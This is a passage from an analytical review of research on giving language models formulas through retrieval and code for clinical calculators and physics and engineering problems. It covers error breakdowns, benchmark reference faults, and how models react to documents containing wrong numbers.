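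GPT-4o's score may also have fallen because the new grading allowed smaller numerical differences. Wang and colleagues describe a tolerance of 0.005 for answers with two or more decimal places, so an answer reached by a correct method could fail because of early rounding. But in their published instructions, they tell the judge to accept "reasonable computational deviations", so it is unclear how strict the grading was in practice. They don't report how much of the drop came from wrong working and how much from the tighter tolerance.

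### Counting the first error

A model that starts with the wrong formula will often look for the wrong values too. Wang and colleagues therefore report a first-error attribution rate for each step, which is the share of wrong answers in which that step was the first to fail. They also report conditional correctness, which counts only the answers in which every earlier step was right.

Khandekar and colleagues also recorded only the first error in each answer, so their results for GPT-4 can illustrate both measures. They used GPT-4 itself to classify the errors, and it was right in 89% of the 200 cases they checked by hand.

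| Outcome per 100 questions | Chain-of-thought | With a worked example |
|---|---|---|
| First error in the formula or rule | 35 | 20 |
| First error in the values | 19 | 13 |
| First error in the arithmetic | 8 | 16 |
| Right | 38 | 51 |

With chain-of-thought alone, the formula is correct in 65% of answers. The values are also correct in 71% of those (46 of 65), and the arithmetic is correct in 83% of the answers that get both right (38 of 46), so overall accuracy is 38%.

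With the worked example, 67 answers reached the arithmetic with the right formula and values, up from 46. The share of these with correct arithmetic fell only from 83% to 76%. Arithmetic errors seem to have doubled, and the share of wrong answers whose first error was arithmetic rose from 13% to 33%. Most of the additional arithmetic errors were probably on questions that GPT-4 would previously have failed at an earlier step.

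### Which errors retrieval and code removed

Wang and colleagues' system, MedRaC, combines retrieval with code execution and needs no extra model training. It uses embeddings to search a knowledge base of MDCalc formulas and adds what it finds to the prompt. The model then extracts the values from the note and writes a short Python program, which the system runs.

The next table gives the errors that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, made on the 940 cases. One answer can contain several errors.

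| Type of error | Chain-of-thought | Retrieval only | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or invented formula | 757 | 211 | 776 | 170 |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 318 | 91 | 74 |
| Misread value | 301 | 213 | 416 | 237 |
| Missing value | 308 | 142 | 430 | 131 |
| Unit conversion | 204 | 107 | 181 | 83 |
| Skipped adjustment for sex, age and so on | 148 | 44 | 93 | 43 |
| Misjudged clinical finding | 305 | 238 | 318 | 223 |
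| Rounding | 11 | 35 | 17 | 22 |

Retrieval alone removed 72% of the formula errors, and code alone removed none. Code alone removed 79% of the arithmetic errors, compared with 25% for retrieval. Retrieval also removed 70% of the skipped adjustments, such as forgetting the 0.85 factor in Cockcroft-Gault.

Retrieval reduced misread values by only 29%, and code alone increased them by 38%. Code alone also increased missing values by 40%. A program needs a value for every variable, so a model that doesn't know the formula may have to guess which values to take from the note. Writing the values into a program may also make such mistakes easier for the judge to see.

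Unit errors fell by nearly half with retrieval but by only 11% with code. A formula entry can include the required units, but a program still runs if its conversion factor is wrong.

A second model judge assigned these labels, and it agreed with human experts only 73–75% of the time on formula, arithmetic and misread-value errors. The difference between 213 and 237 misread values is therefore too small to interpret, but the fall from 757 formula errors to 211 is much too large for mislabelling alone to explain.

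Wang and colleagues also had the model criticize and revise its own answer for up to five rounds. Like majority voting, this corrected slips but not gaps in knowledge. Arithmetic errors fell from 426 to 101, almost as far as with code, but formula errors rose from 757 to 818 and missing values more than doubled.

### Accuracy with one part removed

Wang and colleagues report overall accuracy for MedRaC with each part removed. They don't name the model, but the full system's 64.7% matches only their result for GPT-4o-mini, so the remaining cell uses that model's ordinary chain-of-thought result.

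| | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Without retrieval | 30.7% | 25.6% |
| With retrieval | 53.1% | 64.7% |

Retrieval alone raised accuracy by 22 percentage points. Code added another 12 points when the model had a retrieved formula, but code alone lowered accuracy by 5 points. Code can't correct a wrong formula, which explains why it didn't help on its own. It is less clear why it lowered accuracy, though the increase in misread and missing values for Llama may be one reason.

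Code alone has helped other models. In the published results that Krohn-Grimberghe collected, GPT-4 scored 49% with code, while Khandekar and colleagues found that it scored 38% with chain-of-thought. GPT-3.5 scored 30% with code and 24% with chain-of-thought. Those tests checked only the final answer, so a slightly wrong formula could still pass. GPT-4 also probably knew more of the formulas than GPT-4o-mini, so more of its code would have used correct ones.

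Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) ran a more tightly controlled test in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*. They gave two Qwen2.5 models both the correct formula and the correct values, so the main difference was whether the model or a computer did the arithmetic. They scored the answers against the benchmark's tolerance, without a model judge.

| Model | Model does the arithmetic | Computer runs the model's program | Gain (95% interval), points |
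|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 75.3% | 3.3 (−3.5 to 10.4) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.5% | 90.5% | 7.1 (0.5 to 14.6) |

The gain for the smaller model could be due to chance. About 7% of its attempts to write a program produced no valid answer, which cancelled some of the benefit. Another small model, Mistral-7B, did 8 points worse with code. When the Qwen models had to recall the formula and find the values themselves, they scored only 28% and 45% with code.

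Training can make small models better at writing these programs. Ming, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding*, report gains of 20–30 points from it, although their models still sometimes wrote a wrong coefficient or conversion factor. Another option is to give the model ready-made calculators, which outperformed both retrieval and code in a study described by *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*

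### Two discrepancies in the published figures

Wang and colleagues give two different figures for how often GPT-4o-mini chose the right formula without retrieval: 7.34% in the text and 46.49% in the table. The table is right. Without retrieval, 74.36% of answers were wrong, and the formula was the first error in 71.96% of those. That is 53.51% of all answers, which leaves 46.49% with the right formula. The 7.34% is the share of answers with a wrong formula when retrieval was on. The version in the conference proceedings has the same mistake. Retrieval therefore roughly doubled the share of right formulas, from 46% to 93%, whereas the figure in the text would make the increase more than twelvefold.

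The second discrepancy is in the calculation results. The text attributes them to one judge, DeepSeek-v3, but an appendix attributes the same numbers to DeepSeek-R1. They also can't come from the same set of grades as the overall accuracy. For the full system, the calculation step has a conditional correctness of 97.82% and a first-error attribution rate of 3.23%, which together imply an overall accuracy of at most 59%, not the reported 64.7%.

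The choice of judge makes a large difference to the apparent benefit of code:

| Judge | Arithmetic right without code | Arithmetic right with code |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.5% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.4% | 99.0% |

The percentages measure conditional correctness, so they cover only answers with the right formula and values. DeepSeek-R1 found arithmetic errors in nearly a quarter of the answers written without code, while GPT-4.1 found them in fewer than 4%. Each judge was given only the model's working, not the reference answer, and had to check the arithmetic itself. Language models make mistakes at this task, so some of the recorded errors may be the judge's own. All three judges found fewer errors with code, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The results from Ocampo Osorio and colleagues, which don't depend on a judge, suggest that the benefit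 is modest.

### Finding the formula and using it

Wang and colleagues tested MedRaC's retriever on a knowledge base of the 55 benchmark formulas and on a larger one of 785, which covers nearly all of MDCalc. With all three embedding models they tried, the right formula was always among the top two results in both. It came first at least 95% of the time in the small knowledge base and at least 96% of the time in the large one.

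The search was easy because the questions usually name the calculator. The sodium question, for example, specifies "the Hillier 1999 equation". A question that names no calculator would be harder to match.

The test was also small. All the percentages are multiples of 1/55, so it probably used one question per calculator. A retriever that missed 5% of the time would have a 6% chance of no misses in 55 questions. One embedding model put the right formula first more often in the larger knowledge base (98%, against 95%). Adding formulas cannot move the right one up the ranking, so the entries or the questions probably differed between the two tests.

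Even with both retrieval and code, the judge found formula errors in 170 of Llama's 940 answers and in about 7% of GPT-4o-mini's, although the retriever had found the right formula. A model may not use the retrieved formula, may choose the wrong one of two similar formulas or may copy a coefficient incorrectly into its program. Wang and colleagues don't report how often each happened. The judge's results differed from experts' on about 10% of formula checks, so some of GPT-4o-mini's remaining errors may not be real.

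In the experiment with the Qwen models, 18% of the smaller model's programs and 9% of the larger model's gave a wrong answer even when the prompt contained the correct formula and values. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues examined a sample of these failures and found unnecessary unit conversions and, in scoring tables, points taken from the row next to the right one.

With retrieval and code, most of GPT-4o-mini's remaining errors came after the formula step. Of all its answers, 92.7% had the right formula but only 64.7% were right overall, so roughly 30% of the answers with the right formula were still wrong. Since code did the arithmetic, misread values were probably the main cause.

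These figures also help answer a question from the first section, whether adding retrieval makes the later steps fail more or less often. Of GPT-4o-mini's answers with the right formula, 55% were right overall without retrieval and 70% with it. If that share had stayed at 55%, accuracy with retrieval would have reached only 51%, not 65%.

The later steps therefore failed less often with retrieval. For Llama, adding retrieval to code reduced missing values from 430 to 131 and unit errors from 181 to 83. Retrieving a formula can prevent some value errors because the formula specifies which values the model needs to find.

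### Why equations gained more than scoring rules

The next table compares MedRaC with chain-of-thought and with a worked example, separately for equations and scoring rules. All figures are percentages of answers that passed every step.

| Model | Equations: chain-of-thought | Equations: worked example | Equations: MedRaC | Rules: chain-of-thought | Rules: worked example | Rules: MedRaC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
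| Phi-4-mini | 2 | 16 | 68 | 5 | 12 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 21 | 70 | 7 | 25 | 31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26 | 60 | 69 | 10 | 50 | 46 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 | 63 | 75 | 17 | 59 | 47 |
| Qwen3-14B | 43 | 67 | 78 | 27 | 61 | 50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35 | 50 | 73 | 24 | 53 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 54 | 64 | 43 | 62 | 51 |

MedRaC scored an average of 43 points higher than chain-of-thought on equations and 26 points higher on scoring rules. It also beat the worked example on equations for all seven models, but the worked example did better on scoring rules for five of them, including all the stronger ones.

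Code helps little with scoring rules because the arithmetic is just adding small whole numbers. The hard part is deciding whether the patient meets each criterion. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the note describes a "diffusely distended" abdomen, which suggests mild ascites (fluid in the abdomen) and earns two points. The model treated ascites as absent and gave one point. A retrieved rule can list the points for mild ascites, but it may not include the fact that a distended abdomen is a sign of it. A worked example shows how someone turned the wording of a real note into points, and stronger models seem better at applying that to a new patient.

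Scoring rules also require more decisions. The benchmark's laboratory equations use 3.6 inputs on average, while its risk scores average 11.5, with one using 31. If a model has an independent 95% chance of getting each input right, it gets all of them right in 81% of cases with four inputs but only 54% with twelve. Two mistakes can cancel and give the right total, but the step-by-step grading would still mark the answer wrong.

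The comparison favours the worked example in one respect, because the researchers chose it from the correct calculator instead of making the system search for it. They also tested MedPrompt, which retrieves the three most similar worked cases, whether or not they use the right calculator. On scoring rules, GPT-4o scored 26% with these cases and 43% with no examples. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to irrelevant examples. Worked examples therefore seem to help with scoring rules only if the system can find the right ones. They don't report a test that combines a matching worked example with code.

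### Stronger models and less convenient formulas

Phi-4-mini, the weakest model, gained the most from MedRaC. Its overall accuracy rose 53 points, from 3% to 56%. Krohn-Grimberghe's table lists this gain as if it were an accuracy. GPT-4o rose 16 points, from 44% to 60%, and with MedRaC it did worse on equations than Phi-4-mini, a far smaller model. GPT-4o may sometimes have used a formula from memory instead of the retrieved one, but Wang and colleagues don't investigate this.

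All of these models are old. Newer ones remember more formulas and make fewer arithmetic errors, so retrieval and code should both help them less. In the results Krohn-Grimberghe collected, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 61% with long reasoning and Python. That is close to the 65% that GPT-4o-mini reached with retrieved formulas and code, although the two tests used different versions of the benchmark and different grading.

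As in the heat-shield test, the benchmark and the knowledge base came from the same source, here MDCalc, and the knowledge base contained a formula for every question. For the larger collection of 785 formulas, Wang and colleagues tested only the search and don't report how many final answers were right.

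## Clinical calculators: supplying the formula, and what happens when the source is wrong

In March 2026, Krohn-Grimberghe ran a test on MedCalc-Bench, the benchmark from the previous section, in which every prompt included the specification of the right calculator for the case. The specification was the benchmark's own commented Python code, which gave the formula or scoring table, the inputs and their required units.

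### Results with the formula in the prompt

Krohn-Grimberghe tested two mid-range models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. A third prompt added guidance on how to pick values from the patient's notes.

| Model | Cases | No formula | Formula | Formula and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 1,100 | 51.9% | 81.5% | 82.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 275 | 36.0% | 85.5% | 84.0% |

The formula removed 61% of GLM-4.6V's errors and 77% of GLM-4.7's.

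The scores without the formula are harder to interpret. GLM-4.7 is the newer model, but it scored 16 points lower. Both models could run Python, although the prompt didn't ask them to, and Krohn-Grimberghe ran them in different software. If GLM-4.6V used Python for some of its arithmetic, its baseline already includes some of the benefit of code, and its 30-point gain comes mostly from the formula. GLM-4.7 may have started writing programs only when the prompt contained code to imitate, in which case its 50-point gain combines the two effects. Krohn-Grimberghe doesn't report how often either model ran a program, so 30 points is the safer estimate of the formula's effect.

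The published prompt with the formula also includes an instruction to list each input and its unit before answering, while the original prompt has only an instruction to think step by step. Listing the inputs may have helped by itself, much as the seven-step procedure did in the heat-shield test.

With the formula supplied, GLM-4.6V's remaining errors were mostly misread values and imprecise arithmetic. GLM-4.7 also made both kinds of error under the original prompt. In one note, a 51-year-old man has a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL at an outpatient visit and 2.0 mg/dL in the emergency department six days later. The benchmark's answer uses the second value. GLM-4.7 used the first, which raises his calculated creatinine clearance from 30 to 61 mL/min. In another case, it calculated 0.9938 to the power of 53 as 0.7246 instead of 0.7192. That error is under 1%, so it could exceed the benchmark's 5%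 tolerance only in combination with others.

The guidance included rules for choosing the right hospital visit, yet with it GLM-4.6V got only six more cases right and GLM-4.7 got four fewer. Krohn-Grimberghe also realized at the end of the work that the prompts lacked guidance on converting units. A fuller specification might have prevented some of the remaining errors.

### The estimated ceiling of 95–97%

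With the formula and guidance, GLM-4.6V got 902 of 1,100 cases right. Krohn-Grimberghe gave the 198 failures to GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, with search and other tools, and it solved 140, bringing the combined total to 1,042, or 94.7%. Krohn-Grimberghe judged that 19 of the other 58 cases reflected faults in the benchmark, 10 were too ambiguous to settle and 29 were probably real errors by GPT-5.2. Counting the 19 and the 10 as right raises the combined score to 97.4%.

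The 94.7% figure is an estimate, not a score that any model achieved. It assumes that GPT-5.2 would also have solved all 902 cases that GLM-4.6V got right. If it had failed on 3% of them, the figure would be 92.3%. Retesting only the failures can raise a score but not lower it, and GLM-4.6V itself might have solved some of them on a second attempt. Krohn-Grimberghe also looked for faults in the benchmark only among answers marked wrong, so any wrong answer that matched a faulty reference still counts as right.

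The estimate makes it likely that a strong model can do most of these calculations once it has the formula, but it is weaker evidence about what causes the remaining errors. Krohn-Grimberghe attributes 5–13 points of the original difficulty to arithmetic and 3–5 to finding the values, based partly on the gap between the two models. But GPT-5.2 is also better at reading notes, and it had tools and search, so the gap doesn't reflect arithmetic alone.

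### Having the right formula and knowing which one is right

A model given only one specification also doesn't have to choose which calculator to use. A retriever usually returns several candidates, and choosing between them can be difficult. Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, measured this difficulty with atmospheric science problems in which a familiar formula no longer applies. For example, a linear estimate of carbon dioxide's warming effect works for a small increase in concentration but not for a doubling.

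On 17 types of problem, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 23% right with no help, 54% with a handbook of 60 formulas that included the right one, and 97% with only the right formula. Removing the other 59 formulas accounted for 43 of the 74 points gained.

Choosing the right calculator is easier in MedCalc-Bench because most questions name it, but Krohn-Grimberghe's scores still measure only how well a model does after the search and the choice have succeeded. A working retrieval system would probably score lower.

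### Errors in the benchmark's own calculators

Krohn-Grimberghe also compared all 55 calculators with their clinical sources and found over 20 errors. Nine were in formulas or logic, and the others included programming bugs, wrong thresholds and rounding mistakes. Three of the errors show that a bad source can affect an answer in different ways.

One error was a wrong coefficient. The 2021 CKD-EPI equation estimates how much blood the kidneys filter. For men with a creatinine above 0.9 mg/dL, it is:

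filtration rate = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

The benchmark's equation for men used 0.7, the value for women, instead of 0.9. For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL, the correct equation gives a kidney filtration rate of 69, while using 0.7 gives 51. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease when the rate stays below 60 for three months, so the error could make a man with mildly reduced kidney function appear to have the disease.

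Another was an inverted unit conversion in HOMA-IR, a measure of insulin resistance that multiplies insulin by glucose and divides by 405. Krohn-Grimberghe doesn't say which unit, but it was probably insulin's. The formula needs insulin in µIU/mL, but a laboratory may report it in pmol/L, which has to be divided by about 6. An insulin level of 60 pmol/L is then 10 µIU/mL, and with a glucose of 90 mg/dL, HOMA-IR is 2.2. Multiplying by 6 instead gives 80, which is too high by a factor of 36 (6 × 6).

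The third was a spelling mistake in the code for the Charlson index, which adds up points for age and chronic diseases. The code looked for "liver_diease", found nothing and gave every patient zero points for liver disease. A 62-year-old with severe liver disease and no other condition should score 5, two for age and three for the liver, but the code gives 2. A language model reading the code would probably recognize the typo and add the missing points, but running the code leaves them out.

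Test cases may not reveal such mistakes. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a specification for MELD, a liver disease score, that a language model wrote using 20 example cases. The specification left out two conditional rules. One, for patients on dialysis, mattered in two of the cases, and the other mattered in none. An expert found both omissions by consulting the MDCalc page.

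### How a faulty reference changes the marks

For the man with a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL, the mark depends on whether the grader uses the faulty calculator or the corrected one.

| Model's answer | Faulty reference (51) | Corrected reference (69) |
|---|---|---|
| 51, copying the 0.7 from the prompt | right | wrong |
| 69, using 0.9 from memory | wrong | right |

When the knowledge base and the reference answers contain the same error, a model scores well by repeating it. If only one of them is corrected, a model can lose marks for following the knowledge base. This was possible in Krohn-Grimberghe's evaluation, which supplied the benchmark's original code and called the specification authoritative in the prompt, but used corrected calculators for grading "where applicable".

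The corrections also missed some cases. In APACHE II, a score for intensive-care patients, a mismatch between two variable names stopped the code from adding points for chronic illness. Krohn-Grimberghe documented this error, but it still accounted for 10 of GPT-5.2's 58 apparent failures.

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, concluded that at least 27% of the reference answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the note. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro five times on each of the 1,047 original test cases, with web search and Python but without the reference answer, and generally accepted a result if at least four runs agreed. Besides faulty code, they found misread values and unsuitable questions, such as one that applied the sodium correction for high blood sugar to a patient with low blood sugar.

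Three doctors then recalculated 50 of the most disputed cases. Their results matched the new answers 74% of the time and the original answers 20% of the time. Because these were the worst disagreements, the 20% doesn't describe the benchmark as a whole. Four frontier models scored 16–23 points higher when graded against the new answers. Some of that increase could come from mistakes the models share with Gemini, but the doctors' results suggest that much of it comes from the new answers being more accurate.

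Wrong reference answers also affect training. Ye and colleagues trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the original answers and another on the recalculated ones. Late in training, the copy trained on the original answers averaged 38% on the doctors' 50 cases, and the copy trained on the recalculated answers averaged 52%.

A model that was always right couldn't score 95% if 27% of the references were wrong, but these two figures come from different versions of the benchmark. Ye and colleagues studied the original release, while Krohn-Grimberghe used a later one with corrected labels and fixed more of the calculators. Supplying the specification also makes models follow the benchmark's conventions. Scores from the two versions therefore shouldn't be compared directly.

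### Several correct versions of one formula

A formula can also be outdated, or standard for one purpose and not another. The 2009 CKD-EPI equation, which *Development and Validation of a Dynamic Kidney Failure Prediction Model* (2025) writes out, has nearly the same form as the 2021 one. For men with a creatinine above 0.9 mg/dL, it is:

filtration rate = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age

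An older equation, MDRD, is also still in use. Both older equations originally raised the result for Black patients. According to Ocampo Osorio and colleagues, a US task force of kidney specialists recommended in 2021 that laboratories stop using equations with race coefficients and adopt the new CKD-EPI equation. The next table gives the results for the same 60-year-old man.

| Equation | Filtration rate (mL/min per 1.73 m² of body surface) |
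|---|---|
| CKD-EPI 2021 | 69 |
| CKD-EPI 2009 | 65 |
| CKD-EPI 2009, for a Black patient | 76 |
| MDRD | 62 |
| MDRD, for a Black patient | 75 |

If a model uses the 2009 equation when the 2021 one is required, its answer is 5.6% too low, just outside the 5% tolerance. For a 30-year-old with the same creatinine, the same mistake causes an error of only 3.3%, so the answer would be accepted.

Krohn-Grimberghe lists such conflicts among the three main causes of failure without a supplied formula. Retrieval can resolve them only if it finds the right version. The pages for the 2009 and 2021 equations use almost the same words, so ranking by similarity does little to favor the newer one. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) tested models with medical abstracts from different years and concluded that similarity alone isn't enough for reliable medical RAG. A good entry would include the formula's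 date and whether anything has replaced it.

An older version of a formula can still be the right one, however. Krohn-Grimberghe counts the benchmark's use of MELD-Na as an error and replaces it with MELD 3.0. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues note that the US switched to MELD 3.0 for allocating livers in July 2023, but that MELD-Na is still in use. If a question asks for MELD-Na by name, grading against MELD 3.0 would mark a correct answer wrong.

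### When a document contradicts what the model knows

A model that can give the right number without a document could in principle still give it when a document contains a wrong one. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested this in *ClashEval* with 1,294 questions on subjects including drug doses, sports records and news. For these three subjects, they multiplied the correct figure in the document by factors between 0.1 and 10.

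| Model | Adopted the document's wrong answer when its own was right | Adopted the document's right answer when its own was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |

The models tested are now old, but the results show that a model can use correct documents without accepting every wrong one. Claude Opus used correct documents equally well and adopted about half as many wrong answers.

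Models were less likely to accept larger distortions. One document gave 30 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, while GPT-4o's answer from memory was 20 mg. GPT-4o answered 45 when Wu and colleagues changed the document to 45 mg, but went back to 20 when they changed it to 3, 12 or 300 mg. Models may therefore detect a gross error, such as the 36-fold error in HOMA-IR, but accept a plausible one, such as the 26% error in the kidney equation.

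Retrieval can improve accuracy even when some documents are wrong, but better models need cleaner sources to benefit. On drug doses, GPT-4o was right 58% of the time without a document and 86% with a correct one. Suppose that, when a document is wrong, it keeps its own right answer 33% of the time, as it did across all subjects, and otherwise gets the question wrong. Retrieval would then improve its overall accuracy until about 42% of the documents were wrong. Now suppose a stronger model was right 95% of the time without a document and 97% with a correct one. If it followed wrong documents as often as GPT-4o, it would do better without retrieval once about 3% of the documents were wrong.

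In that comparison, adding four related documents reduced GPT-4o's adoption of wrong answers from 58% to 38%, but it also reduced Claude Opus's use of right answers from 90% to 78%. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 followed documents less often when prompted to use its own judgment than when prompted to adhere to them strictly.

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested strict adherence to sources by requiring a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer only from the retrieved passages or reply that it lacked enough information. When the passages were true but irrelevant, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it got 84% right with no passages. In runs where software was meant to change numbers in the passages, the model no longer correctly answered 37% of the questions it had previously got right, and it repeated a false figure 15% of the time. These rates understate the effect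 of false numbers because the software often found no number to change. They also rest on only 37 distinct questions.

Newer and larger models have the same weakness. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge and ignore the accompanying passage. It gave its own answer 89% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 72% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 34% when the passage contradicted it plausibly. The questions were factual rather than numerical, and some had more than one defensible answer, so the results measure GPT-5.2's ability to disregard a document more than its ability to detect a false one.

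Models can accept even absurd evidence when a question is explicitly about the documents. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatments in reports of real clinical trials with others, including heroin and mustard gas. Nine models mostly accepted the results, and telling them to be sceptical helped only a little. The questions asked what "these studies" showed, so the models were partly doing what the question asked when they accepted the results.

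Systems that search for themselves can also be misled. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), six combinations of research software and language model never reached a particular false conclusion on their own. With one misleading document added, they reached that conclusion 55% of the time on average. Adding more made little difference, and the rate peaked at 61% with three.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test to a misprinted formula in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*. They added wrong equations to mathematics problems that models had already solved, changing a number, an operator or the order of terms. The equations came from a simulated user, not a retriever, but the model still received them in the same prompt as the problem.

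| Model | No wrong equations | Wrong equations | Wrong equations, told to correct them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 86% | 88% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 96% | 57% | 69% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 77% | 26% | 21% |

Without the instruction, the models tried to correct the equations in only 14.5% of cases. Training worked better. Feng and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on about 1,000 examples whose answers began by correcting the mistake, and its accuracy when given wrong equations rose to 96%.

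## Physics and engineering problems with formulas supplied: easy against hard

Most MedCalc-Bench questions name a calculator and need only its formula. Physics exam problems usually don't say which formula to use and often require several in sequence, so they can show whether supplying formulas helps less as problems get harder.

### A formula sheet for small models

Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Reason, Reward, Refine*, tested four small open models, each with 1 to 3.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The largest open models have trillions.

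The knowledge base was a physics formula sheet for India's medical entrance exam. It lists formulas, definitions and constants, from mechanics to modern physics, but has no explanations or worked examples, so a model could find a formula but not a solution to copy. The software split the sheet into 500-character chunks and, for each question, added the three most similar chunks to the prompt.

The next table shows accuracy with chain-of-thought, then with RAG. The first three benchmarks are easier and entirely multiple choice. The last two are harder, and their questions often combine several ideas.

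| Benchmark | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi 3.5 Mini 3.8B | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciEval | 44.5 → 57.4 | 62.7 → 68.1 | 62.3 → 66.9 | 62.4 → 61.0 | 5.4 |
| MMLU, high school | 30.6 → 38.0 | 47.1 → 59.4 | 50.0 → 55.3 | 55.2 → 60.5 | 7.6 |
| MMLU, college | 33.6 → 45.8 | 52.6 → 62.3 | 53.6 → 61.8 | 65.6 → 67.3 | 7.9 |
| JEEBench | 32.5 → 35.5 | 37.5 → 40.0 | 30.2 → 40.8 | 35.9 → 41.3 | 5.4 |
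| PhysicsQA | 21.4 → 28.6 | 30.6 → 36.9 | 27.7 → 31.2 | 33.4 → 41.6 | 6.3 |

RAG helped in 19 of the 20 comparisons. The evidence is weak for Jaiswal and colleagues' claim that the gains narrow on the hard benchmarks. The average gain is 7.0 points on the three easier sets and 5.8 on the two harder ones. JEEBench, one of the harder sets, has only 123 questions, so a score of 35% has a standard error of about 4 points. The gain on SciEval, an easier set, was no larger than the gain on JEEBench.

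The average also combines opposite trends. The gain fell by about half for the two smallest models, from 10.8 to 5.1 points for Llama 1B and from 9.1 to 4.4 for Qwen, but rose for the two larger ones, from 6.0 to 7.1 points for Llama 3B and from 1.9 to 6.8 for Phi.

The answer also depends on how one measures the gain. RAG reduced the number of wrong answers by 14% on the easier sets and 8% on the harder ones, which supports the claim. But it increased the number of right answers by 13% on the easier sets and 19% on the harder ones, which is evidence against it.

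Some of the scores don't match a whole number of questions. For example, 40.00% of JEEBench would be 49.2 questions. Averaging over several runs or giving partial credit could explain this.

The sheet also contains at least one mistake. It relates the coefficients of thermal expansion for length (α), area (β) and volume (γ) by γ = 2β = 3α, which makes β equal to 1.5α. The correct value is 2α, so a model that used the sheet to calculate how much a heated metal plate grows in area would be 25% too low.

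### What the formulas did to each type of error

Four human graders sorted wrong answers on PhysicsQA into three types. Misreading covers using the wrong values and misunderstanding the question. Conceptual errors are roughly the same as formula errors. Calculation errors include mistakes in algebra as well as arithmetic.

Jaiswal and colleagues report each error type as a share of the wrong answers, which can be misleading because RAG also changes the number of wrong answers. Phi's conceptual share rose from 51% to 58% with RAG, but its wrong answers fell from 67 to 58 per 100 questions, so its conceptual errors stayed at about 34 per 100 questions. The next table converts all the shares to errors per 100 questions.

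| Errors per 100 questions | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi 3.5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | 18 → 24 | 6 → 9 | 6 → 4 | 5 → 4 |
| Conceptual | 71 → 57 | 27 → 39 | 53 → 32 | 34 → 34 |
| Calculation | 43 → 32 | 36 → 15 | 27 → 31 | 38 → 15 |
| All wrong answers | 79 → 71 | 69 → 63 | 72 → 69 | 67 → 58 |

On average, conceptual errors fell from 46 to 40 per 100 questions and calculation errors from 36 to 24. Misreading errors hardly changed. This is nearly the reverse of the clinical result, where retrieval removed 72% of Llama 3.1 8B's formula errors but only 25% of its arithmetic errors.

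One likely reason is that the clinical questions usually named the formula, while a model answering a physics question has to work out which law applies before it can use a formula. The three retrieved chunks may also have missed the right formula, and Jaiswal and colleagues don't say how often the search found it. The drop in calculation errors may come from ready-made results on the sheet, such as the range of a projectile, which a model would otherwise have to derive and might get wrong.

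These conversions are rough. The graders labelled only answers that followed a layout with seven tagged parts, which the chain-of-thought prompt didn't ask for, so the labelled answers may not be typical. Some answers also have more than one label, so the three types add up to far more than the total for Llama 1B.

Jaiswal and colleagues also trained the same models to correct their own solutions. During training, GPT-4o found the first mistake in each attempt and gave feedback on it, using retrieved formulas for conceptual mistakes and the output of a Python program for calculation mistakes. When tested without retrieval, the trained models scored an average of 14 points above chain-of-thought on the easier sets and 19 on the harder ones, compared with 7 and 6 for RAG.

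The harder problems were therefore not simply beyond models of this size. The models may have needed practice in using formulas more than the formulas themselves. However, the training problems came from preparation material for the Indian engineering entrance exam, which is also the source of JEEBench's questions, and Jaiswal and colleagues checked only for exact duplicates.

### Separating missing knowledge from a faulty set-up

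A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model lacked a formula or failed to use one it knew. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *EngiBench* by giving models different versions of the same engineering problem. Their benchmark has about 1,700 problems at three levels. Level 1 problems take one step, such as calculating the energy a 200 W drone uses in 30 minutes. Level 2 problems take several, such as checking whether a battery can power a flight that is partly uphill. Level 3 has 43 open-ended design and planning problems from modelling competitions.

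For levels 1 and 2, a language model wrote three new versions of each problem, and people checked them. The first changes the wording, the numbers or both, so that a model can't rely on having seen the problem before. The second adds the relevant formulas, constants, unit conversions and assumptions. The third keeps only the mathematics.

In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a floating platform 2 m wide sinks 0.01 m under a 60 kg load, and the model must estimate its length, given that water has a density of 1,000 kg/m³. The mathematical version used for comparison is just 60 ÷ (2 × 0.01 × 1,000), which is 3.

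If a model fails the ordinary version but succeeds when the prompt states that a floating object displaces its own weight of water, it either lacked the principle or failed to recall it. If it succeeds only on the mathematical version, it failed to turn the description into an equation. If it fails even that version, it can't do the arithmetic reliably.

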